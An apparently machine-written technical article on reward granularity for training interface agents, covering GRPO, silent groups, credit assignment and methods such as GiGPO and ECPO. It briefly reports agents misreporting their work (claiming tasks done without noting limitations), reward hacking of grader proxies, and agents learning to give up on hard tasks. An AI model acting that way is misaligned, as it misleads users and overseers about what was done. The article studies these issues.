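# Reward granularity in reinforcement learning for interface agents: one success signal or several finer rewards

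## Interface agents and the rewards used to train them

An interface agent is an AI model that operates software through its screen. Given an instruction and a screenshot, it clicks, types or scrolls, then receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. Researchers also call these systems GUI (graphical user interface) agents or computer-use agents. Their main attraction is that they can in principle operate any software a person can operate by looking and clicking, even if it has no programming interface. Much business software has none, especially if it is old or proprietary.

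Developers usually train an interface agent on recorded demonstrations first, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, a grader (the program or model that computes a reward) scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In the simplest arrangement, the grader gives each run (one attempt at a task from start to end) a single reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. Many designers replace this single reward with several finer ones, hoping the agent will learn faster or pick up habits that success alone does not require.

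For example, an agent's task might be to change a product's price to 19.99 on a shop's admin website and save the change. A competent run takes about twelve actions and passes four milestones, which are intermediate states or events that mark progress towards the goal.

| Milestone | Actions |
|---|---|
| Open the catalogue | 1 click "Catalogue" in the menu; 2 click "Products" |
| Find the product | 3 click the search box; 4 type the product's name; 5 press Enter; 6 open the product's page |
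| Edit the price | 7 scroll to the price field; 8 click it; 9 select the old price; 10 type 19.99 |
| Save | 11 click "Save"; 12 read the confirmation and finish |

### What the agent can and cannot see

After action 10, the form shows 19.99, but the shop's database still holds the old price. The screen shows only part of the software's state, and sometimes that part is misleading. For example, the login session may have expired, or a colleague may have just changed the same product. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore describes the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete evidence. This model has eight parts.

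The set of hidden states, $\mathcal{S}$, covers everything that determines how the software will behave, including files, databases, network connections and the application's memory. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, such as clicking at coordinates $(x, y)$ or typing a string. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations, usually screenshots, though some agents also get the page's underlying code or the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that software produces for screen readers. The observation model $\mathcal{Z}$ links the hidden state to what appears on the screen, and the transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state after an action. Transitions are probabilistic because pages load late and applications update in the background. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts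 later rewards.

A single screenshot does not settle what state the software is in, so the agent has to choose from its history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$, the sequence of screens and actions so far. In the shop, the product page may look the same before and after saving, and the agent's record of having clicked "Save" is then the best evidence it has. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$: the probability that the model gives to each possible next action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

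$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, \mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

With a one-bit reward, every term in that sum is zero except possibly the last. Hu and colleagues put typical runs at 50 to 200 steps, so the price change is a relatively short task.

### Learning from reward

Mistakes can compound when an agent only copies demonstrations. If the agent makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, one mistake can lead to a screen that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes become likelier. In the worst case, the total error over $H$ steps grows with $H^2\epsilon$ instead of $H\epsilon$. An agent that learns from its own attempts gets practice on those unfamiliar screens and may find a shorter route than the demonstrators took. However, it needs software in which it can safely fail, and training can be slow. Hu and colleagues estimate that each step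 in a live interface can take half a second to two seconds.

The basic method is the policy gradient. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, training moves them in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, \hat{A}_t\Big].$$

The gradient of the logarithm is the change in parameters that would make action $a_t$ more likely in that situation. The factor $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action or the run did than some baseline. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. Most of the difficulty is in choosing $\hat{A}_t$. Working out how much each action in a run contributed to its result is called the credit assignment problem.

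Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model made popular, does without one. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, the grader gives each run a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of run $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

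A penalty keeps the updated model close to a reference copy of itself, so that a few lucky runs cannot change it too much.

Suppose the agent tries the price change eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If it succeeds six times instead, each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The rarer result in the group gets the advantage with the larger absolute value. In this basic form, GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage, whether the action was right or wrong.

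### How a grader decides that the task is done

The most dependable grader is a script that inspects the software after the run. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis illustrates its own script with a task similar to the price change. The agent must enter the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save the file. The script then opens the saved file and checks that C5 contains 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. The second check is needed because an agent can make the requested change along with unwanted ones. In the shop example, an agent that set every product's price to 19.99 would pass a test that checked only the requested product.

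Scripts need access to the software's internal state, which depends on where the agent trains. *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains phone agents on both emulated Android phones and physical ones. The emulators give full system access, so the grader can inspect the app's state and database records. It also uses a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to compare the final screen with the instruction. On physical phones, which don't give this access, the vision-language model grades alone.

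That kind of grader works wherever there is a screen, and developers don't have to write a separate script for each task. But it has the same partial view as the agent. If a product page shows 19.99 in the price field, the grader may be unable to tell whether that price has been saved. Asking the agent would help even less. Artificial Analysis found that in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points in the office tests, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations.

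Some goals, such as writing an email that suits its context, leave no state for a script to test. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, uses scripts wherever possible and models to grade the rest, which makes up 11.53% of the total score. The models answer yes-or-no checklists, and the designers accept a judging prompt only after it is consistently accurate on labelled examples, including wrong results that are easy to mistake for right ones. Even a careful grader measures a proxy for what the user wants, so an agent can still raise the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal, which is called reward hacking.

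All of these graders produce an outcome reward, which the agent receives once, at the end of a run. A process reward scores individual steps or stages within the run. Tang and colleagues use both. After each action, a second model judges whether the action helped towards the goal, using the screenshots from before and after it and the list of earlier actions. Their system combines these step scores with the outcome reward of 1 or 0.

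### Where designers split the reward

A grader can separately score an action's type, such as click or scroll, and its details, such as the position of a click or the text entered. If the agent clicks the field below the price at action 8, the type is right but the position is wrong. If it enters 1999 at action 10, only the text is wrong. According to Hu and colleagues, graders usually check whether the action has the expected type, whether a click falls inside the box around the target, and whether the output follows the required format. The first two checks require a known correct answer for the step. A recorded demonstration provides one, so developers can train on these rewards without running the software.

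Splitting the reward across time means giving it during the run, for single steps or for milestones. If each of the four milestones in the shop is worth 0.25 points, a run that edits the price but never saves gets 0.75, while the one-bit reward would give it 0.

A designer can also score several qualities of the whole run. Two runs may both leave the right price in the database, but one may take twelve actions while the other takes forty and accidentally deletes a discount rule. Both succeed, but they differ in efficiency and safety. Developers already measure these qualities separately when they test finished models. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower is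 better, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%. Each quality could also be used in training as a reward component, one of several separately computed scores that together make up the reward.

The three choices are independent. A designer can score the type and position of every click and still ignore safety, or score safety and efficiency only at the end. Labels in the literature do not keep these choices separate. The "dense" reward described by Tang and colleagues gives a score at every step, but each score is a single judgement of the whole action. The "fine-grained" scoring in *OSWORLD 2.0* uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, and the grader checks them all from the final state so that agents can take different routes to the same result. This produces an outcome score with many possible values but no scores for individual steps. An experiment that favours one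 of these designs is therefore weak evidence for the other.

If a designer adds up a dozen reward components and feeds the total into the GRPO formula above, the agent still receives one number per run. The total ranks the runs more finely, but it does not show which actions earned which rewards. To credit individual actions, the training algorithm has to compute separate advantages for different steps.

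### How good the agents are in late 2026

The standard test for desktop agents is OSWorld, a set of short tasks in real applications, each scored pass or fail. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the current version as of 7 August, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. A system from Intelligence Indeed that can also act through code reaches 90.2%. AndroidWorld is a similar test for phone agents, with tasks in apps on an emulated Android device. Three models score 98% on Artificial Analysis's 52 browser-based office tasks using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, which leaves almost no room for improvement on that test.

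Agents do worse on long tasks. The 108 workflows of OSWorld 2.0 take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% in partial credit, compared with its score of 83.5% on the older test. Scores have risen quickly since. In late November Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. The next-highest completion rate on the list was 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

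Most experiments on reward design use far smaller models, with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues list fourteen openly available agents trained with reinforcement learning, twelve of which have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models of this size usually start from a much lower success rate. On the leaderboard that Yutori reproduces, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeds on 27.4% of tasks, DART-GUI-7B on 40.5% and GUI-Owl-1.5 32B on 55.4%. Holo3, with 35 billion parameters, reaches 80.4%, so size is not the only factor.

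Small and leading agents also fail for different reasons, which limits how far results from one apply to the other. Five of the models that Artificial Analysis audited lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. They lost points mostly by misreading the screen. On the long workflows of *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents carry out single actions well but drop constraints from the instruction, miss messages that arrive midway, and skip the final check of their work. A reward for accurate clicks may therefore improve a 7-billion-parameter model a good deal but do very little for an agent that already clicks accurately.

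## What a single success signal fails to tell the agent

With a one-bit reward, an agent learns about a task only by comparing runs that succeeded with runs that failed. That comparison is impossible if all runs succeed or all fail. Even when the results are mixed, the reward does not show which actions produced them.

### Rare successes and silent groups

If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and a task takes twenty correct steps, it completes the task in about 12% of its runs ($0.9^{20}$). With fifty steps, it completes the task in 0.5% of them. These figures assume that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the run. Real agents may do better, because they can often undo a wrong click, or worse, because mistakes can compound.

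GRPO needs at least one success and one failure in a group. If all the rewards are equal, each one equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight runs per group and a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups contain no success and so give no learning signal. At a 95% success rate, about 66% of groups again give no signal, because every run succeeds. The table combines the two calculations.

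| Steps the agent gets right | Success on 20 steps | Silent groups of 8 | Success on 50 steps | Silent groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 91% | 0.001% | nearly all |
| 90% | 12% | 35% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 3% | 8% | 53% |
| 99% | 82% | 20% | 61% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 85% | 95% | 67% |

Tasks are most useful for training when the agent completes them sometimes but not reliably. Larger groups of runs per task help, but they take more compute. At a 5% success rate, it takes 45 runs per task to reduce the share of groups in which every run fails to 10%.

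Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, counted silent groups while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping). In the first round of training, all eight runs failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups. The untrained model succeeded on 4.4% of WebShop tasks, and at that rate the formula predicts about 11 silent groups out of 16. A higher count is expected because tasks differ in difficulty and successes cluster in the easy ones, but 16 groups are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

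Even when training is stable, a single success signal can leave the agent without new skills. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair software on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs. The training run was stable when it stopped at step 146, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new bug-fixing ability. The small training set, about 280 tasks, probably made the result worse.

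Silent groups can also become more common as training goes on. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports this for phone agents and attributes it to increasingly predictable behaviour, with the agent always passing some tasks and always failing others. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that training checkpoints with a higher share of all-failed problems tend to perform worse. This correlation is weak evidence of causation, because a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

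There is better evidence that groups with little or no variation in reward do harm. The usual training objective includes regularisation terms, such as the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which still affect the update when the advantages are zero. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training tasks by how much the rewards varied within each group. As the variation fell, the gradient from the reward shrank, while the gradient from regularisation stayed about the same. They found that a model's reasoning can then drift towards templates that look varied but hardly depend on the task. Leaving the low-variation groups out of the update improved performance.

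### The same credit for every action

A different problem arises when some runs succeed and others fail. Suppose the agent attempts the price change eight times. All eight runs open the catalogue, four find the right product, and three of those enter 19.99. Two of those three save the change, but the third declares the task finished without saving. As calculated earlier, each action in the two successful runs gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each action in the six failed runs gets about −0.58.

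In the run where the agent forgot to save, it took ten correct actions and one that made the run fail. If we treat the group's proportions as the agent's true chances of success, we can calculate how much each part of that run helped or hurt.

| Part of the failed run | Chance of success afterwards | Change | GRPO advantage of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the catalogue | 2 in 8 (25%) | 0 | −0.58 |
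| Find the product | 2 in 4 (50%) | +25 points | −0.58 |
| Edit the price | 2 in 3 (67%) | +17 points | −0.58 |
| Finish without saving | 0% | −67 points | −0.58 |

The changes add up to −25 points, which is the run's reward of 0 minus the group's average of 0.25. GRPO gets this total right, but it penalizes typing the correct price as much as stopping too soon.

A single success signal does not tell the agent how much credit each action deserves. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, defines this credit as the difference in expected reward between taking the action and taking a reference action from the same state, then continuing in the same way. Measuring it directly requires restoring the software to that exact state, which is often impossible in live software. Zhang also constructs a case where part of the state is hidden,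 so records of text, actions and rewards are not enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

GRPO's errors partly cancel across a group. Opening the catalogue receives a total of $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, which is zero apart from rounding. This is correct because every run opened the catalogue. Finding the right product receives a total of +2.31, since two of the four runs that found it succeeded. The average update therefore points in a sensible direction, even though many individual rewards and penalties are wrong.

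In a successful run of forty actions, 28 of them wasted clicks, GRPO gives each wasted click +1.73. If these clicks don't affect the chance of success, penalties in failed runs cancel out this credit on average, so training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage them. Better credit assignment alone would not change this, because a reward for success alone doesn't favor short runs.

Some of these actions do affect success, however. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's actions with a reference graph built from successful runs. It classed 41.6% of the actions in successful ALFWorld runs as unreasonable, and 39.6% in WebShop. It then inserted four unreasonable steps into the history of one clean ALFWorld run, leaving the state of the simulated room unchanged. Across 50 continuations, the success rate fell from 82% to 58%. At least in this example,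 actions that leave the software unchanged can still lower the success rate by cluttering the agent's history.

Ding and colleagues' figures also suggest that in failed runs, flat credit mostly penalizes actions that deserve some blame. In those runs, 93.1% of actions in ALFWorld and 76.1% in WebShop made no progress. But some of these actions deserved more blame than others. The researchers returned to different points in one failed run, forbade the original action and let the agent continue. Blocking an action followed by a long stretch without progress rescued 24% of continuations, while blocking one near the end rescued none.

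Even a separate score for each turn can hide the fact that the same turn both made progress and caused a failure. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to remove a song from every playlist. In one turn, it deleted the song from one playlist but discarded the record that a second playlist also contained it, which caused the task to fail.

### Does a hundred turns make learning a hundred times harder?

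With flat credit, each run contributes its advantage multiplied by a sum of gradient terms, one for each action. Most of those terms have little to do with why the run succeeded, so they add noise. Zhang claims that when a one-bit reward covers 100 turns, each action's signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. The claim matters for interface agents because OSWorld tasks take 50 to 100 turns by the survey's estimate.

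The factor of 100 comes from variance. For variance to grow in proportion to the number of turns, the result must depend only weakly on any one action, and the gradient terms must be roughly uncorrelated (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic ESOpt*). But noise is more often measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and by that measure 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio 10 times worse. The factor of 100 better describes how many times more runs are needed, because averaging over 100 times as many runs reduces the variance by a factor of 100.

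The claim also assumes that the true gradient stays the same size as tasks get longer. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reward is bounded and the true gradient does not shrink, the variance relative to the squared gradient grows at most in proportion to task length. In their simulated control tasks, the gradient grew with length, which offset some of the extra noise.

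In other tasks, the signal for each step shrinks as the task gets longer. *h1* (2025) analyses long tasks in which every step must be right. In such tasks, the squared signal for a given step, divided by the variance, is roughly proportional to the number of runs times the success rate of the whole task. At 90% reliability per step, going from 50 to 100 steps cuts that success rate by a factor of about 190, so doubling the length does more damage than Zhang's rule predicts for a hundredfold increase. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) states that the variance in the final reward following a given correct action can grow exponentially with length. That cannot hold for a one-bit reward, whose variance never exceeds 0.25, although the signal can shrink exponentially.

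The share of turns that matter may be a better measure of the problem than episode length. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) distinguishes critical turns, where the choice of action affects the result, from routine ones, where it does not. Under its assumptions, perfect credit for each turn improves the signal-to-noise ratio over giving every turn the same credit, by a factor that grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the share of critical turns. The factor is about 10 when one turn in 100 is critical. If every turn is critical, extra length does not increase this advantage.

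In a simulated maze of doors, where some choices mattered and others led to identical paths, turn-level credit had a signal-to-noise ratio 17 times higher than flat credit when one turn in 51 was critical, and 2.3 times higher when every turn mattered. The difference in training was much smaller, with flat credit needing only about twice as many steps to reach the same performance. The experiment did not include language-model agents.

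Routine turns add noise only if the agent varies its actions on them. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's gradient terms tend to be small when it is nearly certain of its choice. So an agent that always opens the catalogue the same way adds almost no noise on those turns, however many such clicks the task requires.

Experiments with language models are consistent with longer tasks being harder to learn from a single success signal, but they do not isolate the effect of length. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, an older method whose critic estimates an advantage for each action. When PPO relied only moderately on its critic, GRPO matched it at batches of 256 to 1,024 runs in single-turn mathematics. In terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, GRPO matched it only at 2,048, the largest batch tested. The two settings also used different models and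 kinds of task. Zheng and colleagues varied length more directly, using Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the model's parameters and keep those that raise the reward. The methods were competitive on the shorter puzzles, but at 15 cells evolution strategies led by 12.5 points, or about four of the 32 test puzzles.

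Zhang qualifies the claim later in the same survey, writing more accurately that gradient variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier". A hundred turns can increase that variance by anything from very little to far more than a factor of 100, depending on how many turns matter, how much the agent varies its routine actions, and how often it succeeds.

### Repetition and giving up

Zhang's main empirical evidence is the "echo trap", a kind of collapse that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified in *RAGEN*. During training, the models began to repeat phrases and patterns of reasoning, and their rewards became less varied before their performance fell. This is weak evidence about long tasks, because the runs had at most five turns and the researchers illustrated the trap with a single-turn task. PPO also collapsed, though usually later, so flat credit cannot fully explain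 the collapse.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a software agent whose average run grew from about 36 turns to 76 during training. The number of runs that a filter marked as degenerate rose from 23 to 194. Some of these lasted more than 60 turns and earned no reward for correctness, and others ended within three turns without editing anything. The agent's validation score still rose from 29.7 to 33.3, so a developer who watched only the score would have missed the problem.

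*MobileGUI-RL* (2025) reports that phone agents trained on sparse rewards often learn to "give up" on difficult tasks. This is unsurprising, because a one-bit reward gives quitting after three steps the same score as failing after fifty. Some designers therefore penalize early exits.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closest to showing that the reward is responsible. After GRPO training, their ALFWorld agent returned to places it had already visited far more often than it went to new ones. In one task, which was to put a hot cup in a cabinet, it found a cup late and carried it around unheated until the 50-step limit. When the researchers added a score for each step, the agent mostly went to new places, and its success rate in familiar rooms rose from 66.3% to 90.0%. However, the scoring instructions explicitly counted needless returns as a lack of progress. The added reward targeted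 this habit directly, so the improvement does not come from better credit assignment alone.

### When the agent never finds the way

A one-bit reward makes it difficult both to determine which of the actions an agent has tried affected the outcome (credit assignment) and to get the agent to try the right actions in the first place (exploration). The two problems are easy to confuse because both keep the success rate near zero.

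In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On an easy version, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, ordinary outcome training worked, and so did three methods that add step-level credit or encourage varied attempts. VinePPO, one of the step-level methods, learned in fewer iterations than ordinary training. On a hard version, with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded at the start, and its success rate stayed at zero under all four methods.

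VinePPO failed because it calculates a step's credit from the change in the chance of success, as in the price-change table above. If every continuation fails, that chance is zero before and after each step, so the step gets no credit. The researchers also tried estimating progress with stronger models, which could solve the hard puzzle 65% or 85% of the time. This gave non-zero credit to about half the steps or more, but the trained model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated words.

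Mixing in easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, let the model learn those first and then solve the hard ones, without any change to the reward or the algorithm. The choice of easier puzzles mattered because some taught habits that did not transfer to the hard version. With two-branch puzzles, the model often learned to check only two branches, and with two-node paths it learned a simple lookup.

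Finer rewards can still help in a group where every run fails, provided that they do not depend on eventual success. Fan and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether each step made progress. In their all-failed ALFWorld groups, steps that reached a new place, opened something or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps, but nearly all of the top-scoring tenth. In the shop, milestone rewards could likewise distinguish a run that found the product from one that never left the home page. But if all eight runs stay on the home page, they all miss every milestone and the group again provides no signal. The agent then needs easier tasks or a demonstration before finer rewards can help.

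## Learning from the success signal alone

Some of the trouble with a single reward of 1 or 0 comes from the training algorithm, so a developer can keep that reward and change how the algorithm divides credit among the actions. This requires only a check of the finished work and avoids adding rewards that designers could get wrong.

### How much can a learner recover from totals?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare a learner that sees the reward of every step (process supervision) with one that sees only each run's total (outcome supervision). Both have a fixed collection of $n$ recorded runs. The second learner can estimate the missing step rewards by least squares. From a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals $R_i$:

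$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i\Big)^2.$$

The main theorem bounds the error of this estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the value predicted from the estimated step rewards, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. $C(\pi)$ measures how well the recorded runs cover what $\pi$ does. The learner can estimate the missing step rewards and then use any algorithm designed for them. Those algorithms already need more data when coverage is poor, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$.

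To keep the bound constant, $n$ has to grow with $H^3$, so a task ten times as long could need a thousand times as many runs. Because this is an upper bound, the number actually needed may be much lower.

The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action. A one-bit reward can meet this condition if every step reward before the last is zero. But then the step rewards add no information to the total, so the two learners get the same information. The result is more interesting when the total combines nonzero rewards from several steps, such as 0.25 points for each of the four milestones in the shop.

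The class $\mathcal{F}$ must also contain the true reward function. If no function in $\mathcal{F}$ can express the rule that the price counts only after the agent has saved it, more data will not fix the estimate.

The last condition is coverage, measured by $C(\pi)$, the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the recorded runs did. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, the actions in the recorded runs were chosen at random, and earlier choices do not affect later states. A policy that always picks the first action takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded runs did, so $C(\pi) = 2$, even though only about one recorded run in a million (1 in $2^{20}$) follows its exact sequence. The theorem improves on a naive analysis because it requires the data to cover only single steps, not whole sequences.

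The success signal alone can be enough because different runs can pass through the same state. An estimate of the step rewards could be too high for one step and too low for another, so that the errors cancel in the run's total. But if many runs with different beginnings and endings share a state, the errors cannot cancel in every combination. When the state includes everything the model has written so far, runs that have diverged never share a state again, and Jia and colleagues note that collecting data that covers the steps then becomes as demanding as covering whole runs. An interface agent that acts on its full history has the same problem, unless the learner can use the software's state instead.

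This does not imply that GRPO learns efficiently, because the theorem concerns a learner that fits $\hat r$ to a fixed set of data, which GRPO does not do. The bound also guarantees nothing if the recorded runs never include a necessary action, such as clicking "Save", because $C(\pi)$ is then infinite for any policy that takes it. Jia and colleagues attribute any observed gap between the two kinds of supervision to "algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties". That is a reason to try a better algorithm before adding finer rewards, though a developer who uses GRPO still faces its limitations.

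The same paper also describes what a better algorithm could aim for. If the learner can restart the software from intermediate states and observe the outcomes, it can estimate how much each action changes the expected reward under some reference policy. Jia and colleagues prove that using these changes as step rewards gives the same optimal policy as the original reward, whatever the reference policy. The +25, +17 and −67 points calculated earlier for the price change are examples. They also prove that using the chance of success after each action as the step reward can favour a worse policy, because the total counts the same good prospects again at every step.

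### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Restarting the software at every step would cost too much. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, reuse the runs that the agent has already made. Their algorithm, GiGPO, starts like GRPO, with a group of runs of one task and a run-level advantage $A^E$ for each. It then searches the group for states that occur more than once, either in different runs or within one run, and compares what happened after each visit. For the action at step $t$ it computes the discounted return

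$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k,$$

which for a one-bit reward is $\gamma^{T-t}$ if the run succeeds at step $T$ and 0 if it fails. Within each group of visits to one state, it subtracts the mean return and divides by the standard deviation. This gives a step-level advantage $A^S$, and the action's final advantage is

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S.$$

The experiments use $\omega = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$.

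Three of the eight attempts at the price change reached the form with 19.99 in the price field. Two of them clicked "Save" and succeeded one action later, for a return of 0.95, while the third declared the task finished and got 0. The step-level advantages are +0.71 for each click on "Save" and −1.41 for stopping. Adding the run-level values gives +2.44 for clicking "Save" and −1.99 for stopping. Under GRPO, stopping gets only −0.58.

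The discount can determine how actions rank, as Feng and colleagues illustrate with a page of search results in WebShop. One run clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. Another clicks "Next Page" and eventually fails. If the purchase comes directly after the right click, the returns are 0.95 for the right item, 0.86 for the wrong one and 0 for "Next Page", and the step-level advantages are +0.81, +0.60 and −1.41. The order is correct, but the wrong click still earns credit because the agent recovered from it. It scores below the right click only because it came earlier, so the two would tie without a discount.

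The researchers trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld and WebShop, with a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. GiGPO's success rate was about 13 points higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 7 to 11 points higher on WebShop. GiGPO needs no extra runs or second model, and it added about half a second to each six-minute training iteration. Over 65% of the distinct states in the ALFWorld groups appeared more than once, though early in training many of these repeats came from agents stuck in loops.

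### When one lucky run decides the credit

Some of these comparisons rest on very few runs. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight runs reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and succeeds. Ignoring discounting, GiGPO assigns +0.38 to each success and −2.65 to the failure. Action A therefore averages −0.05, while action B gets +0.38 from a single run.

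The share of states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, because a better agent mostly repeats one action and only occasionally tries another. Rewards also swung up and down late in training.

GiGPO has a related weakness because it scores each visit by how that run ended. In the shop example, the agent typed 19.99 into the same empty field in three runs. In one of them it later did not save, so typing the right price scores −1.41, the same as stopping too soon. These errors cancel across the group, but they add noise.

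Li and colleagues propose Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), which scores actions instead of visits. If runs that took action $u$ had an average return of $\bar G_u$ over $n_u$ visits, and the average for the state is $\mu$, ECPO uses

$$\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u \bar G_u + \kappa \mu}{n_u + \kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 2$, this treats each action as if it had two extra visits with average results. ECPO then converts the estimates to standardized advantages and multiplies them by a reliability weight,

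$$\rho = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{n}{\tau}\Big)\,\frac{B}{B + W},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the state, $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 2, $B$ is the variance between the actions' averages and $W$ is the variance among runs that took the same action. If all runs took the same action, the weight is zero, so typing the right price no longer attracts a step-level penalty.

In the example with actions A and B, the reliability weight causes nearly all of the reduction in B's advantage. The first formula lowers B's estimate from 1.00 to 0.92, but standardizing inflates the small remaining difference and gives B an advantage of +1.34. The results of action A vary far more than the two averages differ, so the reliability weight is only 0.02, which cuts B's advantage to less than 0.03.

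With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO achieved 92.7% success on ALFWorld and 71.9% on WebShop, compared with 87.5% and 64.6% in the researchers' own runs of GiGPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Collecting more runs per group also raised GiGPO's success on ALFWorld, from 71.9% with four runs to 87.5% with eight and 90.6% with ten, though ECPO scored 4 to 5 points higher at each group size.

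### Using the model's own hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, do without recurring states. After a successful run, their method, HCAPO, adds the final state to the model's prompt and computes how probable each action looks with that knowledge. The underlying theory multiplies the run's return by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

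where $h$ is the probability of the action given the outcome and $\pi$ is its ordinary probability. A ratio above 1 means that the action is more likely in runs that end this way, so it deserves more credit.

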